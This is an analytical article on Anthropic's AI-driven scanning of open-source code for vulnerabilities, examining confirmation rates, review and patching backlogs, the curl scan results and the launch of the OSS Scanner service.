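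The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and found no memory corruption. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label that amused Stenberg because the AI had confirmed them itself. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The team considered the fifth an ordinary bug.

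The report also described about twenty other bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false positives among them and praised the explanations. In this scan, then, the model was good at recognising faulty code but poor at judging whether a fault violated one of curl's security guarantees.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, because he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had come first and had easier bugs to find, and that the model might do better on other code. He considered AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and hoped for more scans.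 On 2 July he added the full report to his post.

### Whether the 91.4% rate survives

Garrity doubted Anthropic's 91.4% because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. He repeated the objection in November in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But a real bug is a true positive even if nobody has fixed it yet, and the number of fixes depends on how much time maintainers have.

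The withdrawals are more relevant, but not all of them count against the rate. Anthropic withdraws a finding when it turns out to be wrong, when it duplicates a known issue, or when its text is corrected, because the new version needs a new fingerprint and a new entry. Only wrong findings count against the rate, which includes duplicates by definition. Some withdrawn findings may also have gone directly to maintainers without a firm reviewing them, in which case they were never part of the calculation.

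The withdrawals known in September could not have lowered the confirmation rate below 86.5%. That figure assumes that a firm had confirmed all 245 withdrawn findings and that all of them were false, which would reduce the confirmed findings from 4,576 to 4,331 out of 5,008.

The curl findings don't refute the rate either. No outside firm had checked them, and five findings from one unusually well-tested project are too few to estimate a rate. The count also depends on the definition of success. curl's maintainers accepted one of the five as a vulnerability, but the dashboard's definition might also cover the ordinary bug, making two. A lenient reviewer might have classed the three documented limitations as real problems that the maintainers would not fix, a category the dashboard also counts.

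A flaw downgraded from critical to low is still real, but the severity gap matters to a maintainer deciding which report to open first. If maintainers gave less than a high severity rating to about half of the findings that both sides rated, a volunteer could reasonably leave many reports for later, even with a 91.4% true positive rate. The dashboard has no total for findings that maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not use it to calculate how often Anthropic's reports met the projects' own standard.

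## What the figures of 2 October 2026 count

The figures of 29,439 candidates and 6,123 reviewed findings come from the dashboard update of 2 October 2026. The candidates come from Anthropic's whole disclosure programme, and the dashboard counts findings from 1 November 2025 onwards. Implicator, a technology news site, reported the figures on 9 October, the day after Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, so a reader could easily mistake the 29,439 candidates for the new service's output.

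The service's information page, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), distinguishes the two, describing OSS Scanner as an optional fast track. The launch post, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), describes the candidates as the work of "the last six months", which would take the count back to 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had logged the wolfSSL certificate flaw on 26 March, so the total includes at least some older findings, and the six months are approximate.

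### The full row

The shares in the table are calculated from the counts. The entries for confirmed and acknowledged findings are estimates based on the updates before and after 2 October.

| Stage | Count on 2 October | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 29,439 | |
| Reviewed | 6,123 | 20.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed valid | about 5,600 to 5,770 | 91% to 94% of reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,333 | 4.5% of candidates |
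| Reported directly | 4,824 | 16.4% of candidates |
| Total reported | 6,157 | 20.9% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | more than 3,635 | more than 59% of total reported |
| Patched upstream | 516 | 8.4% of total reported |
| Advisories published or assigned | 584 | |

The estimate of confirmed findings applies the confirmation rates of 26 August (91.4%) and 2 November (94.2%) to the 6,123 findings reviewed. The August rate is safer. For November, EconoTimes reported 6,376 reviewed and 6,009 confirmed findings, which leaves 367 that the firms had reviewed but not confirmed. In August there were 432, although the firms had reviewed 1,368 fewer findings. The number could fall only if the firms changed some earlier verdicts or Anthropic changed what it counted, so the higher November rate is weak evidence that Claude had become more accurate.

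The total of acknowledged findings on 2 October is known only to have been higher than 3,635, the total on 2 November. Anthropic explains that the total fell between those dates because it had stopped counting duplicates of its own findings.

The 584 advisories outnumber the 516 patches for the same reasons as in August. A single finding can even have two CVE numbers, as with an out-of-bounds write in wolfSSL that Anthropic lists as both CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-6678.

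### Why reviewed and reported findings differ

The firms had reviewed 6,123 findings, and maintainers had received 6,157. These totals are close by coincidence and cover mostly different findings. Accounts of the launch rounded both numbers correctly. Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed approximately 6,000 candidates, while The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026) reported that a little more than 6,000 flaws had gone to maintainers.

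Of the 6,157 findings reported to maintainers, Anthropic had sent 4,824, more than three quarters, directly and without an outside firm's check. That leaves 1,333 that went out after review.

Most of the 6,123 reviewed findings had not been reported through the reviewed route either. The firms had failed to confirm between 350 and 530 of them. That leaves roughly 4,260 to 4,440 findings that a firm had judged real but that were not among the 1,333 reported that way. Some needed no report because they were duplicates or already had a fix, and others were waiting to be reported.

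Anthropic writes on the OSS Scanner page that it sends reports after human review, and that by October it "had reviewed over 6,000 such reports". A reader could conclude that maintainers had received over 6,000 checked reports, but they had received 1,333.

"Unreviewed" is just as easy to misread, because "reviewed" refers only to review by the outside firms. Suppose the two volunteers behind libsatchel ask Anthropic for everything Claude has found in their code. They receive the overflow in the file name along with forty other reports and fix it the next evening, and no outside firm ever looks at it. The dashboard counts the overflow as reported, acknowledged and patched, but it is still among the unreviewed candidates. The wolfSSL certificate flaw, which only Anthropic's own team triaged, is probably among them too.

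The remainder on 2 October was 29,439 minus 6,123, or 23,316 candidates. If firms had reviewed none of the 4,824 direct reports, maintainers already had about a fifth of the remainder, and the other 18,492 candidates had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer. That last number would be higher if firms had reviewed some of the direct reports, but they had probably reviewed few, since Anthropic describes direct disclosure as lacking the firms' independent check.

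In *OSS Scanner*, an analysis for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) calculated from the rounded figures that more than three quarters of the candidates had not been seen by any human at Anthropic. That is about right for the checking that Anthropic organises. The share that nobody has checked is closer to 63%, if the maintainers read what they received.

### What the unreviewed remainder consists of

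The number of unreviewed candidates was 21,119 on 22 May and 21,145 on 26 August. It hardly changed because the firms reviewed 3,108 candidates while the total rose by 3,134. In the 37 days before 2 October, the total rose by another 3,286 and the firms reviewed 1,115, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew by 2,171. Some of the growth since May may come from a broader count, because the first dashboard covered only Mythos Preview and Anthropic now includes candidates from its other models.

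Most of the candidates still awaiting review on 2 October were more than four months old. Claude had produced 23,019 candidates by 22 May. Even if every finding the firms had reviewed came from that group, 16,896 of the group would still have been waiting, or 72% of the unreviewed total. This calculation assumes that Anthropic did not drop old candidates from its total in the meantime.

Claude also rated most of them less serious. In May, it had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates (27%) high or critical. If that share still applied in October, about 7,900 of the 29,439 were rated high or critical. How many of these were still waiting depends on how strictly the firms kept to the most serious findings.

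- If nearly all of their 6,123 reviews went to the serious group, about 2,000 serious candidates remained.
- In the November ledger, Claude had rated 77% of the findings that a firm had assessed high or critical. If the same was true of all 6,123 reviews, about 3,200 serious candidates remained.

On either assumption, Claude had rated roughly nine in ten of the unreviewed candidates medium or low. Even without these assumptions, more than half must have been rated medium or low, because there were 16,817 such candidates in May and the firms have since reviewed too few findings to cover most of them.

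### How many of the 23,316 are real

The simplest estimate applies the August confirmation rate to the whole remainder. 91.4% of 23,316 is about 21,300 real bugs.

This treats the reviewed findings as typical of the rest, although the firms reviewed the most serious ones first. The rate held steady over the summer, but the firms were still starting with the most serious findings.

The only published figures that bear on the less serious findings are from May. Subtracting the serious findings in Anthropic's progress report from the dashboard totals of the same day leaves 148 reviewed findings, of which 139 (94%) were real. These numbers are slightly imprecise because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752 serious findings.

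If those 148 had been a random sample, the true rate for medium and low findings would probably lie between 89% and 97%. But nobody has explained how the firms came to review them. A firm working on a serious flaw might have also reviewed a smaller one in the same file, or chosen a finding because its reproducer worked at the first attempt. Either habit would raise the rate among the 148. Cornelißen points out that the later 97-finding test, which Anthropic published with OSS Scanner, covered only critical and high findings, and that the company gives no accuracy figure for the lower levels.

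There is also reason to expect a lower rate among the candidates that nobody has picked up. Anthropic counts both crashes and "vulnerability hypotheses" as candidates. A crash at least shows that something goes wrong, and the firm only has to work out what. A hypothesis may rest only on reading the code, as the suspicion about libsatchel did before anyone had built the oversized archive. Anthropic has not published how many of the 23,316 are of each kind.

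The number of real findings is also larger than the number of bugs, because several candidates can describe the same bug. One copy of Claude might report that libsatchel crashes while it copies a long file name, and another that it crashes a moment later, when it reads the memory that the name has overwritten. These count as two candidates, and a firm could correctly confirm both, but the maintainers would fix both by changing one line. In November, Anthropic marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, or 22.5%, as duplicates of its other findings. The rate among candidates outside the ledger could be higher, since nobody has prepared those for a report.

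Finally, some of the bugs no longer exist. Of the 202 fixed flaws in VulnCheck's September count, 18 (9%) already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Candidates that have waited since the spring have had more time to be fixed, either because another researcher reported the bug or because a programmer rewrote the faulty function for some other reason.

The next table combines these corrections. The generous case assumes that 91.4% of all candidates are real and that projects have since fixed 9% of the bugs. The cautious case assumes that 91.4% of the 2,000 or so serious candidates are real, that the less serious ones are real half as often, and that projects have since fixed 25% of the bugs. Both cases remove 22.5% as duplicates.

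| | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed candidates | 23,316 | 23,316 |
| Candidates that describe a real bug | 11,600 | 21,300 |
| Separate bugs, without duplicates | 9,000 | 16,500 |
| Bugs still in the project's code | 6,700 | 15,000 |

The remainder therefore probably contained between 6,700 and 15,000 separate bugs that nobody had fixed. The halved rate and the 25% in the cautious case are assumptions that no one has measured. The halved rate matters most, because each change of ten percentage points in the confirmation rate for less serious findings adds or removes about 2,100 real candidates, before the other corrections.

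Anthropic could narrow this range by having the firms review about 400 candidates drawn at random from the remainder, which would give the overall confirmation rate to within five percentage points. The firms reviewed about 30 findings a day between late August and early October, so the sample would take them roughly two weeks. During that time they would mostly review minor findings, which would delay their work on serious ones.

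### New, serious flaws that a maintainer will fix

A real bug may be too minor to count as a security problem, and most of the bugs in the table would be of little use to an attacker. The number of serious flaws is much smaller. In May, reviewers upheld as serious 62.4% of the findings that Claude had already rated high or critical. Such findings make up perhaps a tenth of the 23,316 candidates, so applying that rate to all of them, which gives about 14,500 serious vulnerabilities, overstates the number.

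Applying the same rate to the 3,200 serious candidates under the more generous assumption gives about 2,000. Removing duplicates and the 9% of bugs that projects have already fixed lowers this to about 1,400. A cautious estimate starts from 2,000 serious candidates and assumes that half would keep their rating, since maintainers have tended to rate Claude's findings lower than the outside firms do. About 600 remain after the same deduction for duplicates and a 25% deduction for bugs already fixed.

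So the 23,316 unreviewed candidates might contain roughly 600 to 1,400 new flaws of high or critical severity. Claude also underrates some flaws, which would raise the number. If one in fifty of the about 20,000 candidates it rated medium or low were in fact serious, that would add about 400 before deductions.

It is harder to estimate how many of these a maintainer would fix, because Anthropic does not publish how many of the confirmed bugs projects decline to fix. The patch count can't be used to work this out either. Maintainers had patched 516 of the 6,157 findings reported to them by 2 October, but many of the other reports were still recent, and maintainers may have rejected an unpatched report, accepted it but not yet fixed it, or not read it.

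The range is still useful for judging the size of the problem. A few hundred serious flaws in widely used software are worth a lot of effort to find, and an attacker needs only one. But a maintainer who received all the remaining candidates for a project would spend most of their time on reports that are minor, repeated or out of date.

### The two figures on their own

By 2 October, outside firms had checked 6,123 of Claude's 29,439 candidates. The other 23,316 were unchecked, so it would be wrong to call all 29,439 vulnerabilities. These two figures alone don't show how many findings had reached maintainers.

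The share of candidates that have been reviewed is a poor measure of progress. It rose from 19.1% in late August to 20.8% in early October, while the number of unreviewed candidates grew by more than 2,000. The share also depends on how readily Claude records a suspicion as a candidate. If Anthropic set its scans to log only crashes, the share would rise without anyone reviewing another finding.

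The two figures also do not explain why so many candidates were still waiting for review. The firms may have been too slow, or they may have had little reason to hurry, because thousands of findings they had already confirmed had yet to reach a maintainer.

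## Which step held the findings up

When Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, it blamed the number of waiting findings on a shortage of people to validate them. By that account, human review was the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. Speeding up the bottleneck leads to more fixes, whereas speeding up any other step only changes where findings wait. The bottleneck can be hard to identify because the longest queue may form at a different step.

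Suppose a model finds ten flaws a day in one project, all of them real. A reviewer checks four a day and passes them to the maintainers, who can repair one a day. After 100 days, 600 flaws are waiting for review, 300 are waiting for repair and 100 have been fixed. The reviewer has the longer queue, but a second reviewer would only have moved 400 of those flaws to the maintainers' queue, and the number of fixes would still be 100. The table compares this project with one whose maintainers can repair six flaws a day.

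| Reviewers | Repairs possible per day | Waiting for review | Waiting for repair | Fixed after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 200 | 700 | 100 |
| One | 6 | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Two | 6 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

With one reviewer, both projects have 600 flaws waiting for review. A second reviewer adds 200 fixes in the fast project and none in the slow one. Review limits the number of fixes only when the maintainers run out of confirmed flaws to repair.

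### The speed of each step

Anthropic's totals for 22 May, 26 August and 2 October can be used to calculate average speeds for two periods, the first lasting 96 days and the second 37. The August totals come from EconoTimes and Garrity.

| Average per day | 22 May to 26 August | 26 August to 2 October | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| New candidates | 33 | 89 | 48 |
| Findings reviewed | 32 | 30 | 32 |
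| Reports sent after review | – | – | 6.5 |
| Reports sent directly | – | – | 28 |
| Flaws patched | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The firms kept pace with new candidates over the summer. After 26 August, the number of new candidates per day nearly tripled, but the firms reviewed them no faster, so the backlog grew by about 59 a day.

At 30 a day, the firms would need just over two years to review the 23,316 candidates left on 2 October, assuming Claude produces no new ones. Leaving out the 4,824 findings that maintainers had already received directly would shorten this to about 20 months, if the firms had reviewed none of those.

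Reviewing only the serious findings would take much less time. If Claude rated 2,000 to 3,200 of the waiting candidates high or critical, the firms could review them all in two to three and a half months if no more arrived. But new candidates keep arriving, and if 27% of them were serious, as in May, about 24 serious ones would arrive each day at September's rate. The firms would then have only six reviews a day left for the older ones, which would take between ten and 17 months.

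These speeds are approximate. Garrity noted that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and it may have added candidates to the dashboard in the same way. If it added scans that finished in July to the total in September, the summer speed would be too low and the autumn speed too high. Some of the increase may also come from counting candidates from more models. The review speed is more reliable because it was nearly the same in both periods.

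Thirty reviews a day is about five for each of the six firms. Anthropic still used six firms in November, although each may have assigned more people to the work. Anthropic pays for these reviews, so it could in principle have bought more. It may not have found enough qualified reviewers, or it may have seen little point in confirming flaws faster than it could report them.

### Confirmed findings that nobody had sent

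By 22 May the firms had confirmed 1,726 findings, and maintainers had received 467 reports by that route. Part of the difference of 1,259 could have harmless explanations. Some of the confirmed findings were duplicates, already had a fix or described bugs that the maintainers were unlikely to repair. Others may have gone directly to maintainers who had asked for everything, before a firm confirmed them, and Anthropic could have counted those as direct reports.

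These explanations account for at most a third of the gap. In its progress report of the same day, Anthropic counted 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity that it still planned to disclose "as quickly as possible". Adding the 467 reports already sent gives 1,294 findings, so about three quarters of what the firms had confirmed needed a report.

Reporting then fell further behind. Between 22 May and 2 October, the firms confirmed roughly 30 findings a day, while maintainers received 6.5 reviewed reports a day. Reporting would have kept up only if nearly four in five confirmed findings had needed no report, but in May closer to one in four needed none. The total over those 133 days was 866 reports, slightly more than the 827 findings that were ready at the start. If Anthropic had sent the oldest findings first, almost everything the firms confirmed during the summer would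 still have been waiting in October.

By then, between 4,260 and 4,440 confirmed findings had not gone out by the reviewed route. If two thirds of them needed a report, as in May, the queue held about 2,800 or 2,900. But the ledger, which should include every finding that Anthropic plans to report, had only 191 unsent entries in September. Perhaps most of the confirmed findings had turned out to be duplicates, or perhaps Anthropic adds a fingerprint to the ledger only shortly before it sends the report. The second explanation fits better with the dashboard of 2 November, where Anthropic still wrote that "many additional bugs" had passed review and gone unreported "due to capacity limitations".

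Anthropic does not explain whose capacity it means. The firms check the findings and write the reports, so their staff may have had too little time for both. In October they reviewed far fewer findings while more reviewed reports went out, which is consistent with the same people doing both jobs. But Anthropic also holds findings back on purpose. Its disclosure policy is to pace reports to what maintainers can handle, and according to the dashboard's glossary, its teams consider how many reports a project already has before contacting it. A shortage of maintainers can therefore create a queue at Anthropic. In the invented example, the 300 flaws waiting for repair would wait with the finder if the finder had promised to send only one a day.

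### How Anthropic described the bottleneck

Anthropic named more steps in May than in October. In the May progress report, the bottleneck was "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". On 2 June, when it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic again listed "verifying, disclosing, and patching" and promised to gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. In the launch post of 8 October, it said it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" findings.

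The statements are partly compatible because in May and June Anthropic was discussing what limits the number of repaired flaws, while in October it was explaining why it had triaged only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The speed of validation is an obvious reason for the latter. The 22 May dashboard had already described review as the rate-limiting step, in a sentence about how many flaws Anthropic had disclosed.

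Review only partly explained the delay even in disclosure, because confirmed findings were also waiting. Three quarters of the reports that maintainers received had bypassed the firms. The October wording suited the launch of OSS Scanner, which removes the validation step but does not shorten repairs. Anthropic also acknowledged on the service's page that many projects were "already overwhelmed by the number of reports they're receiving".

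### The case for too few reviewers

The firms confirmed more than nine in ten of the findings they checked, so most of the waiting serious candidates are probably real bugs. Projects can't use Anthropic's findings to fix these bugs until Anthropic reports them. In the meantime, another researcher may report a flaw first, as with the 18 that projects had patched before Anthropic's report arrived, or an attacker with a similar model may find it. Anthropic wrote in November that it was seeing more independent rediscovery as models improved.

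Some maintainers also wanted more findings than the reviewed route gave them and asked for unreviewed ones in bulk. They apparently had time to read them, or expected to have it, so waiting for a firm to review the findings may well have been their main delay.

Checking went much faster outside the open-source programme. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing partners between April and July, against 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scans between April and October. The partners' total comes from a survey of some of them, and each may have had its own standard for "verified". Still, it is more than twenty times as many findings in a shorter time. The partners could put their own engineers on the work, while the open-source programme had six firms.

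SRLabs, a security consultancy, argued after Anthropic's February announcement that verification depends on human effort and that teams under pressure start closing items instead of reducing risk. A shortage of reviewers could therefore also lower the quality of the checks. SRLabs also argued that most security work lies between finding a flaw and shipping the fix, so it did not count a confirmed finding as a result.

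Reviewers are useful even when maintainers are the bottleneck. If a project can repair only one flaw a week, its users are safer when it repairs the worst one first, and someone has to identify that flaw. Reviewers can also do some of the maintainer's work in advance by including a reproducer and perhaps a patch in the report. More reviewers could therefore increase the number of fixes by shortening each repair, an effect the invented example leaves out.

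### The case for too few maintainers

By May, when maintainers had received 530 serious findings, several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The newsletter Resilient Cyber called this the most telling detail in the progress report, because the maintainers wanted fewer reports and had not asked for better ones. That is slightly overstated, since they told Anthropic they needed more time to design patches, and a better report can save some of that time. But faster review alone would have sent them even more reports.

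Anthropic's reports were a small part of what some projects received. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) collects accounts from several of them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, complained in May that duplicates had made its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because many people were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. The team behind OpenSSL, a cryptography library that secures much of the internet's traffic, said in August that it was receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Christopher Robinson, the Open Source Security Foundation's chief technology officer, said the problem had shifted since the spring from worthless reports to a flood of relevant ones.

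Review by Anthropic's firms cannot prevent other people from sending duplicates. If five researchers report the same kernel flaw and a firm confirms a sixth report of it, the kernel's maintainers still have six messages to read.

The patch count also supports this view, with some reservations. Between May and October, maintainers received about 34 reports a day and patched about three reported flaws a day. Anthropic later found that many of the reports were duplicates. The count also misses some patches, and many reports were too recent for a fix or described minor flaws that a sensible maintainer would leave for later. Even so, maintainers were unlikely to be running out of reports to work on. The programme as a whole looks like the slow project in the invented example.

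Other institutions later in the process were short of people too. Resilient Cyber also wrote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains a national database of published vulnerabilities, had reclassified about 29,000 backlogged CVE records as "Not Scheduled". Users and companies rely on such databases to decide which updates to install first, so a finished fix can still reach them late.

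### Organisations that repair their own code

Companies fixed flaws in their own software much faster than open-source projects did. In May, Anthropic contrasted the 2,100 patches by Claude Security customers with the 97 in open source. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives another example, as all of those issues were in Anthropic's own systems. "Security issues" is a broad term, though, and may include wrong settings and outdated components, which are easier to correct than faulty code in a library.

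Commercial software publishers also patched and disclosed more flaws. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs that notable organisations disclosed in June, about 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Organisations with paid security teams could evidently handle far more flaws once they made it a priority.

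These comparisons do not show which of the two explanations is right, because a company's engineers both check the findings and fix them. They do not need an outside firm, a confidential report or an agreed disclosure date. They could be faster because they check faster, because they fix faster or because there is no handover between the two steps.

Firefox is a more useful comparison, because it is open source but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version, Firefox 150. Open-source projects with paid staff can therefore fix vulnerabilities quickly. But money does not guarantee repairs. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix".

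### Apache's attempt to save maintainers' time

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, tried to reduce the work that each finding causes. Over three days in August, it scanned 230 code repositories through Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) gives two reasons for doing so: two scans by Alpha-Omega had produced detailed and useful results, and AI-written reports were going to arrive at Apache projects anyway. Even good reports could take more time than maintainers had, so the foundation preferred to run the scans itself, on terms the projects set.

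Most of the human work came before the scan. The committees that run 75 projects, with more than 180 repositories between them, each wrote a threat model. They listed the components that matter, the inputs the software trusts, the protections the operator is responsible for, and the design decisions they did not want to argue about again. The foundation's security team checked every threat model against the code before using it.

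libsatchel's maintainers could have done the same by stating once that only an administrator may write the configuration file. The model would then leave out every finding that depends on a hostile configuration file, and neither a firm nor a volunteer would have to reject them one at a time. Apache found that scanning with a reviewed threat model also cost about a fifth less, because the model spent less effort rediscovering documented decisions.

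Each finding came with a draft patch that had gone through a separate review. Apache ranked the reports by how soon a maintainer should deal with them, given how people run the software. It wrote that a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches "is not the first thing a volunteer should spend a Saturday on". Sensitive findings went to each project's private list, and the projects decided when to fix them.

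Apache said the results had few false positives, but it didn't report how many findings, errors or fixes there were, and it thanked Anthropic for donating the capacity. Its account is therefore better evidence of what maintainers lacked than of how well the method works. The foundation could scan 230 repositories in three days, and it put its effort into not overloading the people who would read the results. It also needed a central security team to organise this, and two volunteers maintaining a popular library don't have one.

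### Funds and coalitions

Most of the help that companies and governments announced in 2026 was for checking and repairing flaws. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers assess and fix the flaws reported to them. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called such commitments "a genuine start" and argued that other open-source security funds should receive similar support.

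On 21 August Anthropic added the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) lists three uses for it: patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund pays in Claude usage credits, which can cover drafting a patch but not the time a volunteer spends testing it and deciding whether to accept it.

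Poireault counted at least five industry initiatives that companies and foundations had announced within about two months:

- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, concentrates on the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use.
- Chainguard introduced Athena in mid-June.
- The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June, and Anthropic supports it.
- The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance comes from the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector.
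- Nvidia introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July.

The US government launched its own programme, Gold Eagle, the same month. It is supposed to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and coordinates repairs.

The sponsors evidently believed that repair needed help, but their belief is weaker evidence than the maintainers' own accounts. Some sponsors also have customers to protect. A fix that Red Hat prepares for its customers helps everyone else only if it reaches the original project. A clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports, which would save maintainers time without adding reviewers or programmers.

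### Different bottlenecks in different projects

The 23,316 unreviewed candidates are spread over many projects whose maintainers have very different amounts of time to handle reports. wolfSSL's maintainers released a fix for the certificate flaw 13 days after receiving the report. If they had no other reports waiting, a month in a firm's queue would have delayed the repair by a month. For a team like the Linux kernel's, which could barely manage its security list, the same month might have made no difference.

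The figures for the whole programme do not support the claim that review limited fixes. The firms checked about 32 findings a day, five times as many as Anthropic reported after review and ten times as many as maintainers patched. Doubling the number of reviewers would have shortened the review queue, which was the most visible one, but most of the extra confirmed findings would probably have joined those already waiting to be reported or patched.

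Sending unreviewed findings to an overloaded project could reduce the number of fixes, because maintainers who have to check the findings themselves have less time for repairs, which are already the slowest step. A project with time to spare can do the checking and gets its findings months earlier. Anthropic made a similar distinction in October when it offered unreviewed findings to more projects. It described OSS Scanner as a service for projects that could already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

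## OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October 2026 without human review

Until October 2026, a project that wanted Claude's unreviewed findings had to ask Anthropic for them. In *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, Johnson (2026) reports that these requests led the company to build OSS Scanner. A project signs up once, and Anthropic then scans it from time to time and sends whatever the models find.

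Anthropic begins its argument with the shortage of reviewers, who had checked only about a fifth of the candidates. It writes on the service's page that human review protects projects from false positives but delays the reports. The firms had confirmed more than nine in ten of the findings they checked, so for projects that had time to check findings themselves, human review mostly added a delay.

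The launch post also cites CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in it at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. This supports dropping the review less strongly than the firms' confirmation rate does, because the score measures how many known flaws a model can find and is a poor guide to how many of its other reports are wrong. But the firms do more than confirm bugs, and in the new service software or the maintainers do the rest of their work.

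Anthropic had warned in April that it might have to relax human review. It did so only for projects that ask, and others still get reviewed reports. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) presents the service as part of a larger programme and concedes that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Johnson writes that the long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching, so the service is also an early trial of working without the firms.

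### Signing up

Suppose the two volunteers behind libsatchel want to join. One of them opens a pull request in Anthropic's public OSS Scanner repository on GitHub, proposing a change that Anthropic can accept or decline. The request adds a folder for libsatchel, with a short configuration file that gives the address of the project's code and a contact for the reports. The folder also needs a Dockerfile, a list of instructions that a computer follows to set up an isolated environment, install everything libsatchel depends on and build the program.

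Only a core maintainer may apply, and Anthropic checks this by hand. The reports contain working demonstrations of unfixed flaws, so without this check a stranger could sign up in libsatchel's name and receive attacks on every mail server that uses the library.

Anthropic made the service opt-in because maintainers know how much time they have, and Anthropic can't judge that from outside. In the spring, some maintainers had asked it to slow down, while others had asked for everything it had. A project that declines may still have to handle the same flaws, reported in a less orderly way. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that if curl had not asked for the findings, somebody else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

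Anthropic borrowed the idea and most of the entry criteria from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has run fuzzers on open-source projects since 2016. Both services look for established projects that matter to infrastructure and to users' security. They favour programs that a remote attacker can reach or that many people or other projects depend on. Anthropic also considers a project's age, how often it changes, its licence and its criticality score, a measure of importance from the Open Source Security Foundation. It usually rejects new projects and modified copies of existing ones. These criteria direct expensive scans to code where a flaw would do the most damage. libsatchel would probably qualify, because anyone who can send an email can reach it.

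OSS-Fuzz has also long sent its reports without human review, but a fuzzer reports crashes that actually happened, along with the input that caused them. Claude also reports logic flaws, which no crash confirms, so its reports require more trust.

By 10 October, Cornelißen had counted nine projects in the repository. They included Bitcoin Core (the main software of the Bitcoin network), the package manager Homebrew, and the cryptography libraries Botan and NSS.

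### Telling the scanner what counts

The volunteers can also give the scanner guidance, including a threat model. This guidance can cover which parts to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity, and what kind of patch the project would find useful (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). It addresses the error Mythos Preview made with curl in May, when three of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were limitations that curl had already documented.

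Writing the guidance need not take long. *not a security issue* (2026), an essay on how projects can head off unsuitable reports, recommends a list of exclusions followed by a short threat model. Most projects can describe who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the software protects in three or four paragraphs. Each exclusion should name a pattern, say that it does not qualify and give a reason. The essay credits such a list with preventing unsuitable reports in a scan of curl, and predicts that most maintainers will write the exclusions first, as bad reports come in.

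For libsatchel, an exclusion might read: "Hostile configuration files are not a vulnerability, because only an administrator can write them, and an administrator can already replace the whole program." A model given only the rule would still report an overflow triggered by a hostile plug-in directory, but the reason lets it work out that the same exclusion applies wherever only an administrator can write.

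An exclusion can also hide a real flaw. If a hosting company later lets its customers edit their own configuration files, one customer could use the overflow to attack another. The scanner would keep leaving out the overflow until the volunteers changed the guidance file, so they have to keep that file up to date in return for the time it saves on every scan.

### From the scan to the email

The scanner uses the Dockerfile to build libsatchel and then searches it without an internet connection. With a working build, Claude can test a suspicion by running the program. For example, it can try the archive with the 4,000-byte file name and see whether libsatchel crashes. Working offline limits what can go wrong when a model writes and runs attack code, because the code can't reach outside servers. It also means the Dockerfile has to install every dependency in advance.

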